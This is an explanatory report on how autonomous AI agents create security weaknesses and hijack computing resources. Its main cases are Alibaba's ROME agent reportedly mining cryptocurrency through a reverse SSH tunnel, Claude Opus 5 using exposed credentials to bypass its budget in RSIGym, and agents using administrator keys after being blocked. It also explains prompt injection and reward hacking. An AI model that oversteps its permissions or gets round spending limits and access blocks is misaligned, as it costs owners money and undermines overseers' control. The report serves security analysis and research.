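# Security weaknesses created by autonomous AI agents, and cases of agents hijacking computing resources

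## What agents can reach, and what counts as hijacking

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act on a computer as well as write text. Agents write and test programs, browse the web, manage email and calendars, and run machine-learning experiments that last for days. For this they need access to processors, cloud accounts, stored passwords and subscriptions to other AI models. Resource hijacking means using computing power, paid services or accounts without the permission of whoever owns or pays for them. Criminals did this with ordinary malware long before agents existed, but agents create more ways for it to happen. An agent can use its legitimate access for something nobody asked for, and an outsider can exploit that access by misleading the agent, without breaking into the machine.

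### The loop of action and result

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, told the US standards agency NIST in March that "AI agent" has no settled definition. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. This software, also called the harness, supplies the model's instructions and limits as well.

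Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the parts of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work together. When a user asks Codex to fix a failing test, for example, the harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working folder and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in the folder. The harness, not the model, executes the call. It then appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can use the result to choose the next command. The loop ends when the model returns a message without another tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

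Every file, web page or error message that a tool returns enters the same stream of text as the user's instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if it were an instruction. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a supplier's web page that contains a hidden line telling any agent reading it to send the user's invoices elsewhere. The user never sees that line, and according to Anthropic the agent has no reliable way to tell it from legitimate tool output.

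### What each grant of access adds

At worst, a model without tools can write something false or foolish. But a small company that wants an agent to look after its web shop might extend the agent's access step by step.

An agent with access to a shell, the program through which a user types commands to a computer, can do whatever its user account can do. It might mistakenly delete the wrong folder or leave a process running at full load over the weekend. An attacker who steers the agent can start their own program on the same processor. Agents use the shell heavily. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four agents trained a small language model for 104 hours, and 97 per cent of their tool calls ran shell commands.

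The usual limit on a shell is a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep programs inside it from reaching anything outside. For the shop, this could be a virtual machine that holds a copy of the code and has no connection to the customer database. A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. As Bolin described Codex in January 2026, its sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with the harness, and tools the user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

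Next, the agent needs to download packages from a public registry, because most software depends on libraries that other people wrote. Downloads usually require some outbound access, the ability of a program inside a network to open connections to the outside. If the agent picks a malicious library, a stranger's code runs with the agent's permissions. A company can limit outbound access by putting an internal server between the sandbox and the registry, but a weakness in that server is serious because both sides can reach it. A shared package server was involved in the case of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face.

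A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission, such as the key the shop's software uses to log in to its payment provider. It lets the agent also reach machines the company does not own. The sandbox restricts what programs can access locally, but not what the key gives access to once a request leaves the sandbox. Anyone who copies the key may be able to use it from elsewhere, and the payment provider sees only that the key is valid.

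In the cases so far, the hardware on the premises limits how much computing anyone can waste. A cloud account removes that limit because its holder can rent new machines at will. The agent may start fifty servers for a test and never switch them off. A thief may even switch on services that the victim was not using, as MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) notes.

Unlike the other grants, a payment limit puts a figure on the possible loss. A limit of 200 dollars a month caps the monthly loss at that amount only if something outside the agent, such as the bank or the cloud provider, enforces it. The agent can exceed a limit that is only written in its instructions, or one that it can change with its own credentials.

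### Why an agent might overreach without an attacker

Part of the answer is that developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. For example, a model might try a mathematics problem many times while a program checks each answer, and training then reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. A model scored on whether a program passes its tests, for instance, can also earn the score by rewriting the tests.

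Researchers plan for this when they design experiments. Zhou and colleagues kept the grading program outside their agents' sandbox and never told the agents about a second set of test questions. Reward hacking can lead to resource hijacking when extra processors, network access or money would raise an agent's score, or when training rewards free use of tools and the agent sometimes uses them for things outside the task. The obvious case for checking whether this has happened in practice is Alibaba's ROME agent, which reportedly mined cryptocurrency during training.

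Misunderstandings can do as much harm. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either.

### What the MITRE catalogue counts as resource hijacking

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. Its entry T1496, *Resource Hijacking* (2019), covers adversaries who use systems they have taken over for resource-intensive tasks, which may leave less capacity for the rightful users. MITRE lists the entry under "Impact", its category for the damage an attacker does once inside. Since September 2024 the technique has had four sub-techniques, some of which fit agents better than others.

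| Sub-technique | What the thief uses | Fit with agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute Hijacking | Processor time, often for cryptomining | Close: many agents work on servers with strong processors |
| Cloud Service Hijacking | Paid online services, including hosted AI models | Close: agents hold the keys to such services and run on such models |
| Bandwidth Hijacking | The victim's internet connection and address | Partial: mostly a step towards something else |
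| SMS Pumping | The victim's text-message system, to collect fees from a telephone company | Poor: the fraud needs telephone numbers and a payout, and a web form is often enough |

Cryptomining means running computations that earn cryptocurrency, which uses electricity and processor time. According to MITRE, servers, cloud systems and containers (lightweight, isolated packages in which programs run) are common targets because they have spare capacity and an intruder can quickly create more of them. Developers often run agents on these same systems.

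MITRE's Cloud Service Hijacking category includes LLMjacking, the hijacking of someone else's paid access to AI models. The victim pays for the thief's queries and may run out of quota. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes such attempts as industrial in scale, though Kaspersky sells protection against them.

The catalogue's wording assumes an adversary, and an agent that diverts its own operator's machines is not obviously one. Its detection advice also suits agents poorly. MITRE recommends looking for sustained high processor load together with suspicious commands and connections to mining networks, but high load is normal on a machine where an agent legitimately trains models. In the Athanor campaign, jobs held the GPUs (the processors used for training) for 93 per cent of the available hours. On such machines, only the commands and the network traffic are useful signals.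 MITRE has begun to widen the catalogue, and its *Updates* (2026) records new AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques in the release of 13 October.

### What a diverted machine costs

Suppose someone diverts a server with 8 GPUs for 72 hours, taking 576 GPU-hours. Zhou and colleagues priced GPU time at $3.49 per hour, the median on-demand rental price across 41 cloud providers in the week of 5 October 2026. At that price, the loss is about $2,010. The diverted time would equal nearly a fifth of the 3,086 GPU-hours their whole four-day campaign used.

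This is roughly what the owner would pay to replace the lost computing time. The thief can earn much less. CSO Online reported on Smominru, a network of more than half a million hijacked machines that, by one security firm's estimate, had mined at most 3.6 million dollars by January 2018, or about seven dollars per machine. The comparison is loose because rental prices and mining income are different measures, but it suggests why a single training server could be worth hijacking when ordinary computers were worth hijacking only in large numbers.

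### Who wants the hijack

The same mining program on the same server can have quite different origins, and the cases in this field become muddled when one word covers them all. They separate according to who wants the resource taken:

- The agent acts beyond its instructions. Neither its operator nor any outsider asked for the hijack.
- Somebody with authority over the agent told it to, usually researchers who want to know whether it can.
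- An outsider takes over an agent that belongs to someone else, for example by prompt injection, and spends the owner's resources through it.
- An outsider sends an agent of their own against other people's systems, as they might use any other attack tool.

NIST draws similar lines. It lists attacks on a model, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security, for example through "specification gaming" (a near synonym of reward hacking). It excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The list has no separate category for experiments in which the agent follows orders, which is reasonable because nobody's security has failed. This report needs one because these experiments show only what an agent can do. An agent that copies itself to another machine on request gives only weak evidence about what it would do unasked.

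It can be hard to separate attacks by an outsider's own agent from the more ordinary case of a person who asks a model for help. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 560 used AI to prepare attacks, such as by writing malware, and 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. Anthropic included only accounts it knew enough about, all of them users of its own models, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The figures count people who had AI help at some stage, so they don't measure how often agents carried out a whole attack.

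To classify a real case, an investigator needs the agent's instructions, the record of its tool calls and the material it read. A trace of the mining program or an unexpected bill is not enough, because a sentence planted in a web page can make an agent under an attacker's control look like one that disobeyed its instructions. Operators hold most of the records needed, and outsiders seldom see them in full.

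### Purpose, permission and barriers

A thief may want a resource for its own value, such as processor time for mining or queries to an expensive model. A thief may also use a resource for another purpose, such as relaying traffic through a server so that an attack seems to come from the server's owner, or keeping stolen files in a storage account. Bandwidth can be taken for either reason, and MITRE describes intruders who sell the victim's connection to proxy services and others who use it to scan the internet for further targets. When the resource serves another purpose, the bill may be trivial and the harm may fall on third parties, so the price of the resource is a poor guide to how serious the incident was.

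Some attackers only want to run up the victim's bill. ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, calls this *Cost Harvesting* and distinguishes it from resource hijacking, in which adversaries use the resources for their own purposes. A variant for agents, *Agentic Resource Consumption*, covers outsiders who push an agent into needless and expensive tool calls. The owner's invoice may look much the same whether the attacker uses the resources or wastes them.

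An agent may gain a resource by exceeding its permission, using access it already has in a way the owner did not agree to, or by breaking a technical barrier, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to leave its sandbox. Anthropic describes an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The agent broke no technical barrier, because the user had given it access to the calendar. Anthropic argues that US guidance on security incidents, which is based on acts "without lawful authority", has no category for this.

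That is persuasive for the calendar, where the user's wishes are unclear, but less so for hijacking. CSO Online repeats a security firm's account of a bank employee who set up a cryptomining system under the floorboards of the data centre. Being allowed into the building did not authorise the employee to mine there, and an agent given eight GPUs for a training job is not authorised to mine on them either. A harder case is an agent that finds a working key in a file it may read and uses it for a task the key was not meant for. A software patch would not have prevented this, because the system accepted the key. The owner would have had to keep the key out of the file or restrict what it could access.

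## Alibaba's ROME agent and the report of cryptomining

At the end of 2025, a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published a long technical paper about a coding agent called ROME. One page reports that an agent, without being asked, opened a hidden connection out of the company's cloud and used the company's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. The page gives no figures or logs. A later account, apparently from the same team, describes something much milder.

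### How the team built and trained ROME

*Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) describes ROME as a language model with about 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), of which about 3 billion are active at a time. The team started from Alibaba's Qwen3 model and trained it mainly for programming work in a terminal. ROME solved 57.4 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, and 24.7 per cent of those in the harder Terminal-Bench 2.0. A model with these scores can plausibly download and run a program.

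The model works with three pieces of software. iFlow CLI is the harness, and ROLL handles the reinforcement learning. ROCK creates a separate sandbox for each task and can run tens of thousands at once. One ROCK component controls outbound access and can apply different network rules to each sandbox. The team uses "trajectory" to mean the full record of an attempt at a task, including every command and response.

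Before reinforcement learning, the team trained ROME to imitate trajectories from stronger models, including Qwen3-Coder-480B and Anthropic's Claude. Several models therefore ran commands in the team's sandboxes at some point, which makes the incident harder to interpret.

### What the firewall flagged

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptomining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a break-in or misconfigured rules for outbound access.

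The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. Wang and colleagues then compared the firewall's timestamps with their own training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and executed code. They also found in the model's logs that the agent had initiated the calls that led to the traffic.

The paper highlights two actions. The agent set up a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, and it used GPUs for cryptomining, which took computing power away from training. SSH is a standard way to log in to a remote computer. Firewalls usually block such logins from outside, but with a reverse tunnel the inside machine opens the connection, and the outside computer can then send traffic back through it. According to the paper, no task prompt asked for either action, and neither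 was necessary to complete a task.

The matching timestamps are the best evidence in the account, because the firewall and the training system kept separate records. But the paper gives only the conclusion of that comparison, without the logs. It also doesn't give the number of episodes, the task prompts or the currency, say whether the mining earned any coins, or identify the computer at the other end of the tunnel. It omits the GPU-hours lost too, so nobody outside the company can calculate what the mining cost.

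The wording also becomes firmer as the passage goes on. At first, the firewall detects "traffic patterns consistent with cryptomining-related activity". The next paragraph presents the mining as fact without identifying what confirmed it, such as a mining program on disk or a wallet address.

The paper also doesn't specify which GPUs the agent used. If the team had assigned GPUs to the sandbox for the task, the agent exceeded its permission without breaking through any barrier. If the GPUs belonged to the training process, the agent must have escaped its sandbox, which would be a much more serious failure of ROCK.

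### Which model acted

The paper leaves unclear whether the agent was ROME, though most retellings assume it was. The passage appears in the part on how the team composed its training data, and it dates the trouble to when the team was "rolling out the instances for the trajectory", which sounds like recording attempts for later use. The team ran several harnesses with different language models for that work. It then used the resulting safety examples in "subsequent post-training", which suggests that reinforcement learning had not yet happened. On this reading, the agent could have been one of the teacher models.

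Yet the same passage refers to "RL traces", attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning and states that the mining diverted computing power from training. A teacher model doesn't learn while it produces examples for another model, so the team's reinforcement learning could not have changed the teacher's behaviour.

An early version of ROME may have misbehaved in a first round of reinforcement learning, and the team may then have added safety data and trained again. That would explain why the paper describes the incident under data, since the added data was the fix. This seems the most likely reading, but the paper doesn't confirm it. If Claude or the large Qwen model did the mining, the incident would not be evidence about ROME's training, and it would concern models with far more users.

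### Motives added by the press

The paper attracted little notice until March 2026, when news outlets picked up the passage. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* called the mining a "side hustle". Several other articles gave a reason for it. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Hijacks Cloud GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining* said the agent "figured out" that more computing power would improve its work, although mining uses up computing power. Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* said the optimisation process had identified extra computing power and money as useful. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* said the agent had not made a conscious decision, but still explained the mining as a way to achieve a high score.

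None of these motives is in the paper. They probably come from Wang and colleagues' description of the events as "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. In writing on AI safety, an instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) makes this connection explicitly and cites the theory that powerful AI systems will seek resources whatever their final goal is. But a side effect doesn't serve a goal, so the phrase has conflicting implications and can't support that theory.

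News reports changed other details too. According to heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*, the researchers ruled out prompt injection and any other manipulation. The paper rules out only that the task prompts requested the behaviour, which leaves open the possibility of an instruction planted in a file the agent read. Axios and Live Science both report that the researchers tightened the agent's restrictions afterwards, but the paper's passage on the incident describes only new training data. Live Science also reports that the behaviour did not occur during the training stage, apparently because the paper says the first warning came from the firewall and not from the training curves.

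The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its incident monitor as *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*. The entry does not independently confirm the report, because an AI system wrote the text and the reasons given for listing the case are about a wrongful-death lawsuit, deleted emails and AI-powered toys, not ROME.

### A second account

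While the story was spreading, an X account called FutureLab2025 posted a different explanation, which readers took to be Alibaba's reply. According to the post, the team had asked a model to investigate abnormal processor use on a server as part of a security audit. The model went "off-script" and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process it could examine. The post said that safety monitoring caught this immediately and that nothing outside an isolated sandbox was affected.

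The account's name is similar to that of the lab behind ROME, so it probably belongs to the lab, but anyone could have registered it. The project page of Alibaba's *ROLL* credits the software to the Taotian Future Living Lab and Alibaba's AI Engine Team, and has a badge for an X account. ROLL Team's *Elite RL Research Team*, a page about the group, lists ROME among its work. The model appeared on the sharing site Hugging Face under the name FutureLivingLab.

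The two accounts differ on almost every point that matters for security:

| Point | Wang and colleagues | Post by FutureLab2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Unnamed; no prompt asked for mining or a tunnel | An audit of abnormal processor use |
| Action | Mining on GPUs, a reverse tunnel, probing of the internal network | A simulated miner |
| Frequency | Repeated violations over several runs | A single incident |
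| Place | "Outside the bounds of the intended sandbox" | Inside a strictly isolated sandbox |
| Outside contact | A tunnel to an external address | No effect on anything external |
| Discovery | A firewall alert that the team first took for an ordinary incident | Immediate detection by safety monitoring |

A single harmless event in an isolated sandbox cannot be the same as repeated violations and a working tunnel to an outside address. Either the post describes one mild episode out of several, or one of the accounts is wrong. Loose wording could explain some of the other differences between the accounts. The "bounds" of a sandbox might mean the rules for what an agent may do in it, and "safety monitoring" might mean the firewall. A simulated miner could also set off a firewall if it tried to contact a real mining network.

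Where the paper and the post conflict, the paper deserves somewhat more weight, because its named authors wrote it before any bad press and describe how they traced the traffic. The post appeared when the company had good reason to reassure people. But it mentions a task that would explain a miner, which is the paper's most conspicuous omission.

### Weighing the explanations

The explanation that drew the most attention, that the agent sought resources as a means to a goal, has little support. The agent's reward depended on passing unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, and cryptocurrency wouldn't help with that unless the agent had somewhere to spend it. A written plan by the agent to earn money for its task would be strong evidence, but the team quotes no such plan and states that the mining was unnecessary for the task.

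The mining may have been exploration that nobody penalised, a more mundane explanation that fits the pattern of alerts better. During training, a model samples many different attempts at its tasks, and a few of them will be strange. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about servers, including reports of criminals who mine cryptocurrency on them. With thousands of sandboxes running, an action that occurs once in ten thousand attempts would still turn up at irregular intervals. This doesn't explain why an agent exploring aimlessly would complete something as specific as a working miner.

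The audit task in the post explains this. Such exercises exist. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate hacked machines, includes computers with planted miners. In one of its scenarios, the miner is disguised as a routine database process, and the agent receives alerts only about the intruder's remote connection. An agent staging such a scene might well produce both a miner and an outbound connection, so a misread task could also account for the tunnel. But a real tunnel to a real outside address goes well beyond a simulation, and the post doesn't mention a tunnel.

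When a cloud server starts mining cryptocurrency, an outside intruder is usually responsible. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described a criminal group called Rocke that removes Alibaba Cloud's security tools from hijacked machines before installing a miner. The matching timestamps are evidence against an intruder who acted independently of the agent, but much weaker evidence against one who worked through it. The team drew its tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. If the agent installed a malicious package from one of them, or followed an instruction hidden in its files, the traffic would begin just when the agent executed code, and the logs would show the agent making the call. An employee could also have planted such code, though no published evidence suggests that one did.

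Finally, the authors may have embellished a minor event. The passage is more dramatic than the rest of the paper, and a frightening incident helps to justify a new set of safety data. An employee of Pangram Labs, which makes software to detect AI-written text, reported that the software classed the incident passage as machine-written and most of the paper as human-written. This is weak evidence of embellishment, since people also use language models to polish true stories. Pure invention seems unlikely, because the authors didn't advertise the incident in their abstract or conclusion and, if the post is genuine, a model did do something with a miner.

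The most likely explanations are that the agent misread its task and that training did not penalise its exploration. Both could be true, because a test-based reward would not have discouraged the agent from creating the incident it was supposed to investigate. A malicious package or planted instruction is the next most likely explanation, since the published evidence barely addresses that possibility.

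### How training could reinforce an action nobody asked for

Wang and colleagues divide each trajectory into chunks. A chunk runs from one interaction with the sandbox to the next and usually ends in a tool call. The reward comes at the end, when the attempt passes all its unit tests, and training then passes it back to the earlier chunks by the formula

G = γ^d × R

Here R is the final reward, d is the number of chunks between this one and the end, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that reduces the credit for earlier steps.

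Suppose an agent repairs a program in ten chunks and starts a miner in the background during the sixth. The tests check the program but not network activity, so the attempt passes and R is 1. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.95, the sixth chunk receives a credit of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, the same as a useful step in that position would. Training then makes everything in that chunk more likely in similar situations, including the command that started the miner.

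One such episode isn't enough to make the agent mine regularly, however. The probabilities of all possible next steps add up to one, so when the agent succeeds without mining, training makes the steps it took more likely and mining less likely. If mining doesn't affect the test results, the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out on average in the basic version of the algorithm, and the frequency of mining drifts up or down by chance. It would rise steadily only if mining tended to accompany success, for example because a general readiness to install and run unfamiliar programs also helps with the real tasks. If the miner slowed the tests until they timed out, training would make mining less likely.

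Reinforcement learning can therefore more easily explain why a strange action persists than where it came from. To show that mining "emerged" under reinforcement learning, as they claim, the authors would need evidence that it became more common as training went on.

ROME could also have learned to mine more directly, through imitation. If a teacher model had started a miner in an attempt that passed its tests, and that attempt had entered the training data, ROME would have learned to copy it. The team excluded steps from imitation if they caused an error or were irrelevant to the current subtask. A miner that started without trouble would not have caused an error, so the relevance rules or the later filters, which looked for tool use that didn't fit the task, would have had to catch it.

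### Records that would settle the matter

Alibaba presumably holds, or once held, most of what an investigator would need:

- The prompts and files of the affected tasks would reveal whether the agent was working on a security audit, and whether a package or a planted instruction had led it astray.
- The commands and any written reasoning just before the miner started would give the best available evidence of a purpose, although a model's stated reasons are not always the ones that drive its behaviour.
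- The wallet and the address at the far end of the tunnel could point to a criminal group, an employee or one of the public services that let developers open such tunnels.
- The version of the model in each episode, together with the share of attempts that involved mining, would show which model acted and whether training made the behaviour more frequent. Running the same tasks on the original Qwen3 model would provide a baseline.

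Even a redacted log of a single episode would help, because the explanations predict such different things in the moments before the miner started.

### The safety data the team built

After the incident, Wang and colleagues reviewed the logs of their whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups. "Safety & Security" covers harmful actions, whether the agent takes them unprompted or under an attacker's influence. "Controllability" concerns whether the agent stays within human-set limits during long tasks. "Trustworthiness" concerns whether its behaviour is honest and traceable, which includes not tampering with logs.

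The team then collected, bought and synthesised examples of such problems, and built a system that inserts them into ordinary tasks. In the paper's example, an agent is supposed to edit code but is nudged towards changing protected system files because that would be quicker. The system can place the hazard in the prompt, the code repository or a tool's description. The team also generated example solutions that avoid the hazard, and planned to use them for both imitation and reinforcement learning.

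This training is a sensible response to prompt injection and tempting shortcuts. It fits the reported incident less well because, according to the paper, nobody had planted anything in those tasks. An agent that has learned to avoid planted hazards may still do something strange in a task without one, and a reward based only on unit tests will not penalise it. The most direct check would be to rerun the original tasks and count the violations before and after the new training.

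The paper reports no such count, and its benchmarks measure only how well ROME performs its tasks. The model's public download page, FutureLivingLab's *ROME-30B-A3B*, advertises "Production-Grade Safety" and testing against unauthorised access, but it gives no safety results and doesn't mention the mining.

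## An agent that went around its spending limit

A much smaller incident than ROME's mining is less well known but far better documented. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du et al., 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model the researchers were testing as an agent, found a way to query other AI models without the cost counting against its budget. A program was monitoring the run, which the researchers stopped after about six cents' worth of use.

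### How the experiment limited spending

RSIGym is an environment for testing how well agents can do AI research. The agent receives a weaker model, called the target, and tries to raise the target's score on a benchmark, such as a set of competition mathematics problems. In the main experiments, the agent is allowed to create training data, choose the training settings and rewrite the target's harness.

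The agent works in a container without a GPU and uses five services for the expensive work. These train the target, run it, evaluate it, provide sandboxes and give access to a "teacher", a strong model whose answers can serve as training data. The researchers keep the credentials for the companies behind the services and give the agent a single platform key. Before each call to a service, a central program checks that the key permits the call and that enough money remains, and it records the cost afterwards. Once the budget is gone, the agent can't start anything that costs money, and any training in progress stops. The agent can look up its balance at any time.

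Most runs had a budget of $500. In the experiment where the bypass occurred, the only permitted teacher was Opus 5, the agent's own model, so the agent could buy answers only from another copy of that model.

### The uncounted route

The queries that drive an agent's own steps cost money too, and Meng and colleagues paid for these outside the budget. The credentials for these queries were in the agent's container, where the agent could read them.

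Shortly after the run started, Opus 5 listed the container's environment variables (settings that programs on a machine can read) and found the credentials. It then wrote scripts that used them to send requests and checked its balance before and after each request. The balance didn't change. The credentials also worked for other models, and the agent sent requests to about 14 models in all. The credentials thus gave it a way around both the budget and the restriction on teachers.

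The monitoring program was also an AI agent, and it read each active run's steps and use of the services in real time. It reported the requests, and the researchers stopped the run. By then 15 requests had succeeded, using about 102,000 tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text), or $0.06 at list prices. Opus 5 had not yet submitted a finished system, and the researchers left the run out of their results.

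Opus 5 used valid credentials and did not break through a technical barrier. Separate billing was reasonable in itself, since it gave every agent the same budget for experiments regardless of how much its own queries cost. It became a weakness because the agent could read the credentials and they gave access to many models instead of one.

The test harness in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, had a similar flaw. It left keys from four AI vendors in every agent's environment, although at most one was for the agent's own model. The spare keys were probably of little use, because the containers could reach only the agent's own vendor and a local stand-in. When a harness runs inside the container, researchers can't block that vendor too, because the harness needs the connection to reach the model.

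### How often it happened

The published RSIGym results cover 41 runs, 13 of them by Opus 5. These exclude the stopped run, so the team started at least 42 runs, at least 14 of them by Opus 5. Meng and colleagues don't give the total. The monitoring agent followed each run, and the team reports one budget bypass.

If Opus 5 had exactly 14 runs, one bypass would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.2 and 34 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). The case shows that a current model can go around its spending limit during ordinary research work, but it provides almost no evidence of how often this happens.

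In one published run without internet access, Opus 5 also tested the limits of its environment. Early on, it tried to direct an evaluation job to a model server in its own sandbox that would have recorded the incoming requests. The network rules blocked the attempt, and the agent continued with permitted work. The run later passed the team's three audits, which checked for training on test questions, a swapped model and suspicious behaviour.

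*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) gives a better estimate for a related behaviour, based on 4,032 trials in which agents worked under a restricted database account. The agent saw an administrator's credential in 106 trials and used it in 24 of those, or 23 per cent. In 18 of the 24, the database had blocked a change the agent tried to make, and the agent then looked through the tables, found the credential and made the change as administrator. This suggests that agents often use credentials they come across. But all 24 trials involved one of two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and no money was at stake, so the rate may be different for Opus 5.

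### What six cents can show

The $0.06 is less than one eight-thousandth of the run's budget. It is that small mostly because the monitoring agent and the researchers reacted quickly. Nobody knows whether Opus 5 would have gone on to produce training data through the free route, because the run ended while it was still testing the route. The requests averaged about 6,800 tokens, which is long for a check that a model answers, but models that reason at length before replying can use that much on an easy question.

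A shortage of money doesn't explain the behaviour. The agent found the credentials shortly after starting, when it had spent almost nothing. Across its five published runs in the main experiments, each with a $500 budget, Opus 5 spent only 76 per cent of the money. The agent may have been more attracted by a wider choice of teachers than by free queries. Yet it checked its balance around each request, so it was at least finding out whether the queries counted towards its spending.

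Even large-scale use of the route might have cost little. The test requests averaged $0.004 each, so 4,702 of them, one for each record in the largest training set in the main experiments, would have cost about $19. Useful training examples would probably need longer answers and more expensive models, though. The damage to the research would have been more serious. Meng and colleagues compare agents that have the same budget and permitted tools, and a target trained on answers from a dozen other models would have made Opus 5 look like a better researcher than it was.

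This problem did affect another project's results. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 85 tasks that involved repairing or completing scientific software. One agent, running on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, had a key for an aggregator, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one account. The agent used the key to call other models on 20 tasks and solved 13 of them. The researchers then had the provider restrict the key to an approved list of models and ran the tests again. The agent's score on the 85 tasks fell by about a fifth, from 36.5 to 29.4 per cent.

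The aggregator key also weakened the limits on outbound access. Some of the models available through it could browse the web, so an agent in a container without internet access could have used one of them to fetch a page.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) also mentions, in one sentence, an informal run in which an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was building a coding harness and tested it on models outside the permitted set. The paper gives no figures for this run, so the case shows little more than that the behaviour isn't confined to Anthropic's model.

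### Breach or unclear rule

Meng and colleagues call the incident a "budget hack", which implies that Opus 5 broke a rule. Their account doesn't quote the agent's instructions. The restriction on teachers was part of the permissions attached to the platform key, and the teacher service checked those permissions on every call. Opus 5 could have learned of the restriction from its instructions, the services' documentation or a refused request, or it might not have known about it.

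If the instructions named Opus 5 as the only permitted teacher, the requests to other models broke that rule, or were at least a step toward breaking it. If the instructions mentioned only a budget for platform services, the case that the agent broke a rule is weaker, because the requests didn't use those services and the agent could have thought the credentials were meant for its use. The balance checks fit both readings, since an agent would make them whether it was looking for a free route or trying to learn what its requests cost.

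On the published evidence, Opus 5 exceeded its permission, because the researchers had supplied the credentials only for running the agent. It is unclear whether Opus 5 knowingly disobeyed.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the rule was much clearer. Agents had ten hours on one GPU to train a small model for a particular benchmark. Some benchmarks used an OpenAI model to grade the answers, so the agents had a working OpenAI key. A notice in the evaluation script prohibited them from using OpenAI's service for anything except grading.

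About two and a half hours into one run, an agent based on GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the key and switched to public datasets. Several training attempts then failed. About seven hours into the run, the agent ran a script that used the same key to generate training data, without mentioning the rule again.

Rank and colleagues suspect that when the agent broke the rule, the notice had already dropped out of its context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Harnesses shorten the record of a long session to make it fit, and a rule can get lost. They found only one such case, and report that adding the notice made this use of the key much less common.

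The wording of instructions seems to matter in other cases too. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which research agents rarely reward-hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. The exact instructions Opus 5 received would therefore be more informative than the size of the bill. If they included a clear prohibition, the incident would be an exception to this pattern and more worrying.

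### Limits on time and computing power

An early and widely repeated example comes from the AI Scientist, a system the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented in 2024 that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. The company reported that the system sometimes modified and launched its own execution script. Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* reproduces the details from the company's blog. In one run, the script called itself endlessly. In another, the experiments took too long, and the system tried to extend the time limit instead of making its code faster.

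The system may never have changed the limit that the harness enforced. The timing code that Sakana showed resembles code from the experiment file, which the system was supposed to edit, more than code from the harness. The endless restarts used up computing power either way, but they look more like a programming error than an attempt to obtain more of it.

A more recent case involves computing power directly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure during internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access to the model, then restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring. According to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*, one example was the model "exploring other compute resources without a clear reason". This is at most a near miss, because the quoted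 behavior is looking at other machines rather than using them.

Limits do hold in some experiments. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, limited each run's Python programs to 18,000 seconds of processor time. Software in the container counted the time, blocked new programs once the time ran out and stopped any that ran over. Two runs exceeded the limit, by at most 17 seconds, or about 0.1 per cent. As in RSIGym, the limit did not cover the model's own text generation. A spending cap likewise covers only the costs that somebody has connected to it.

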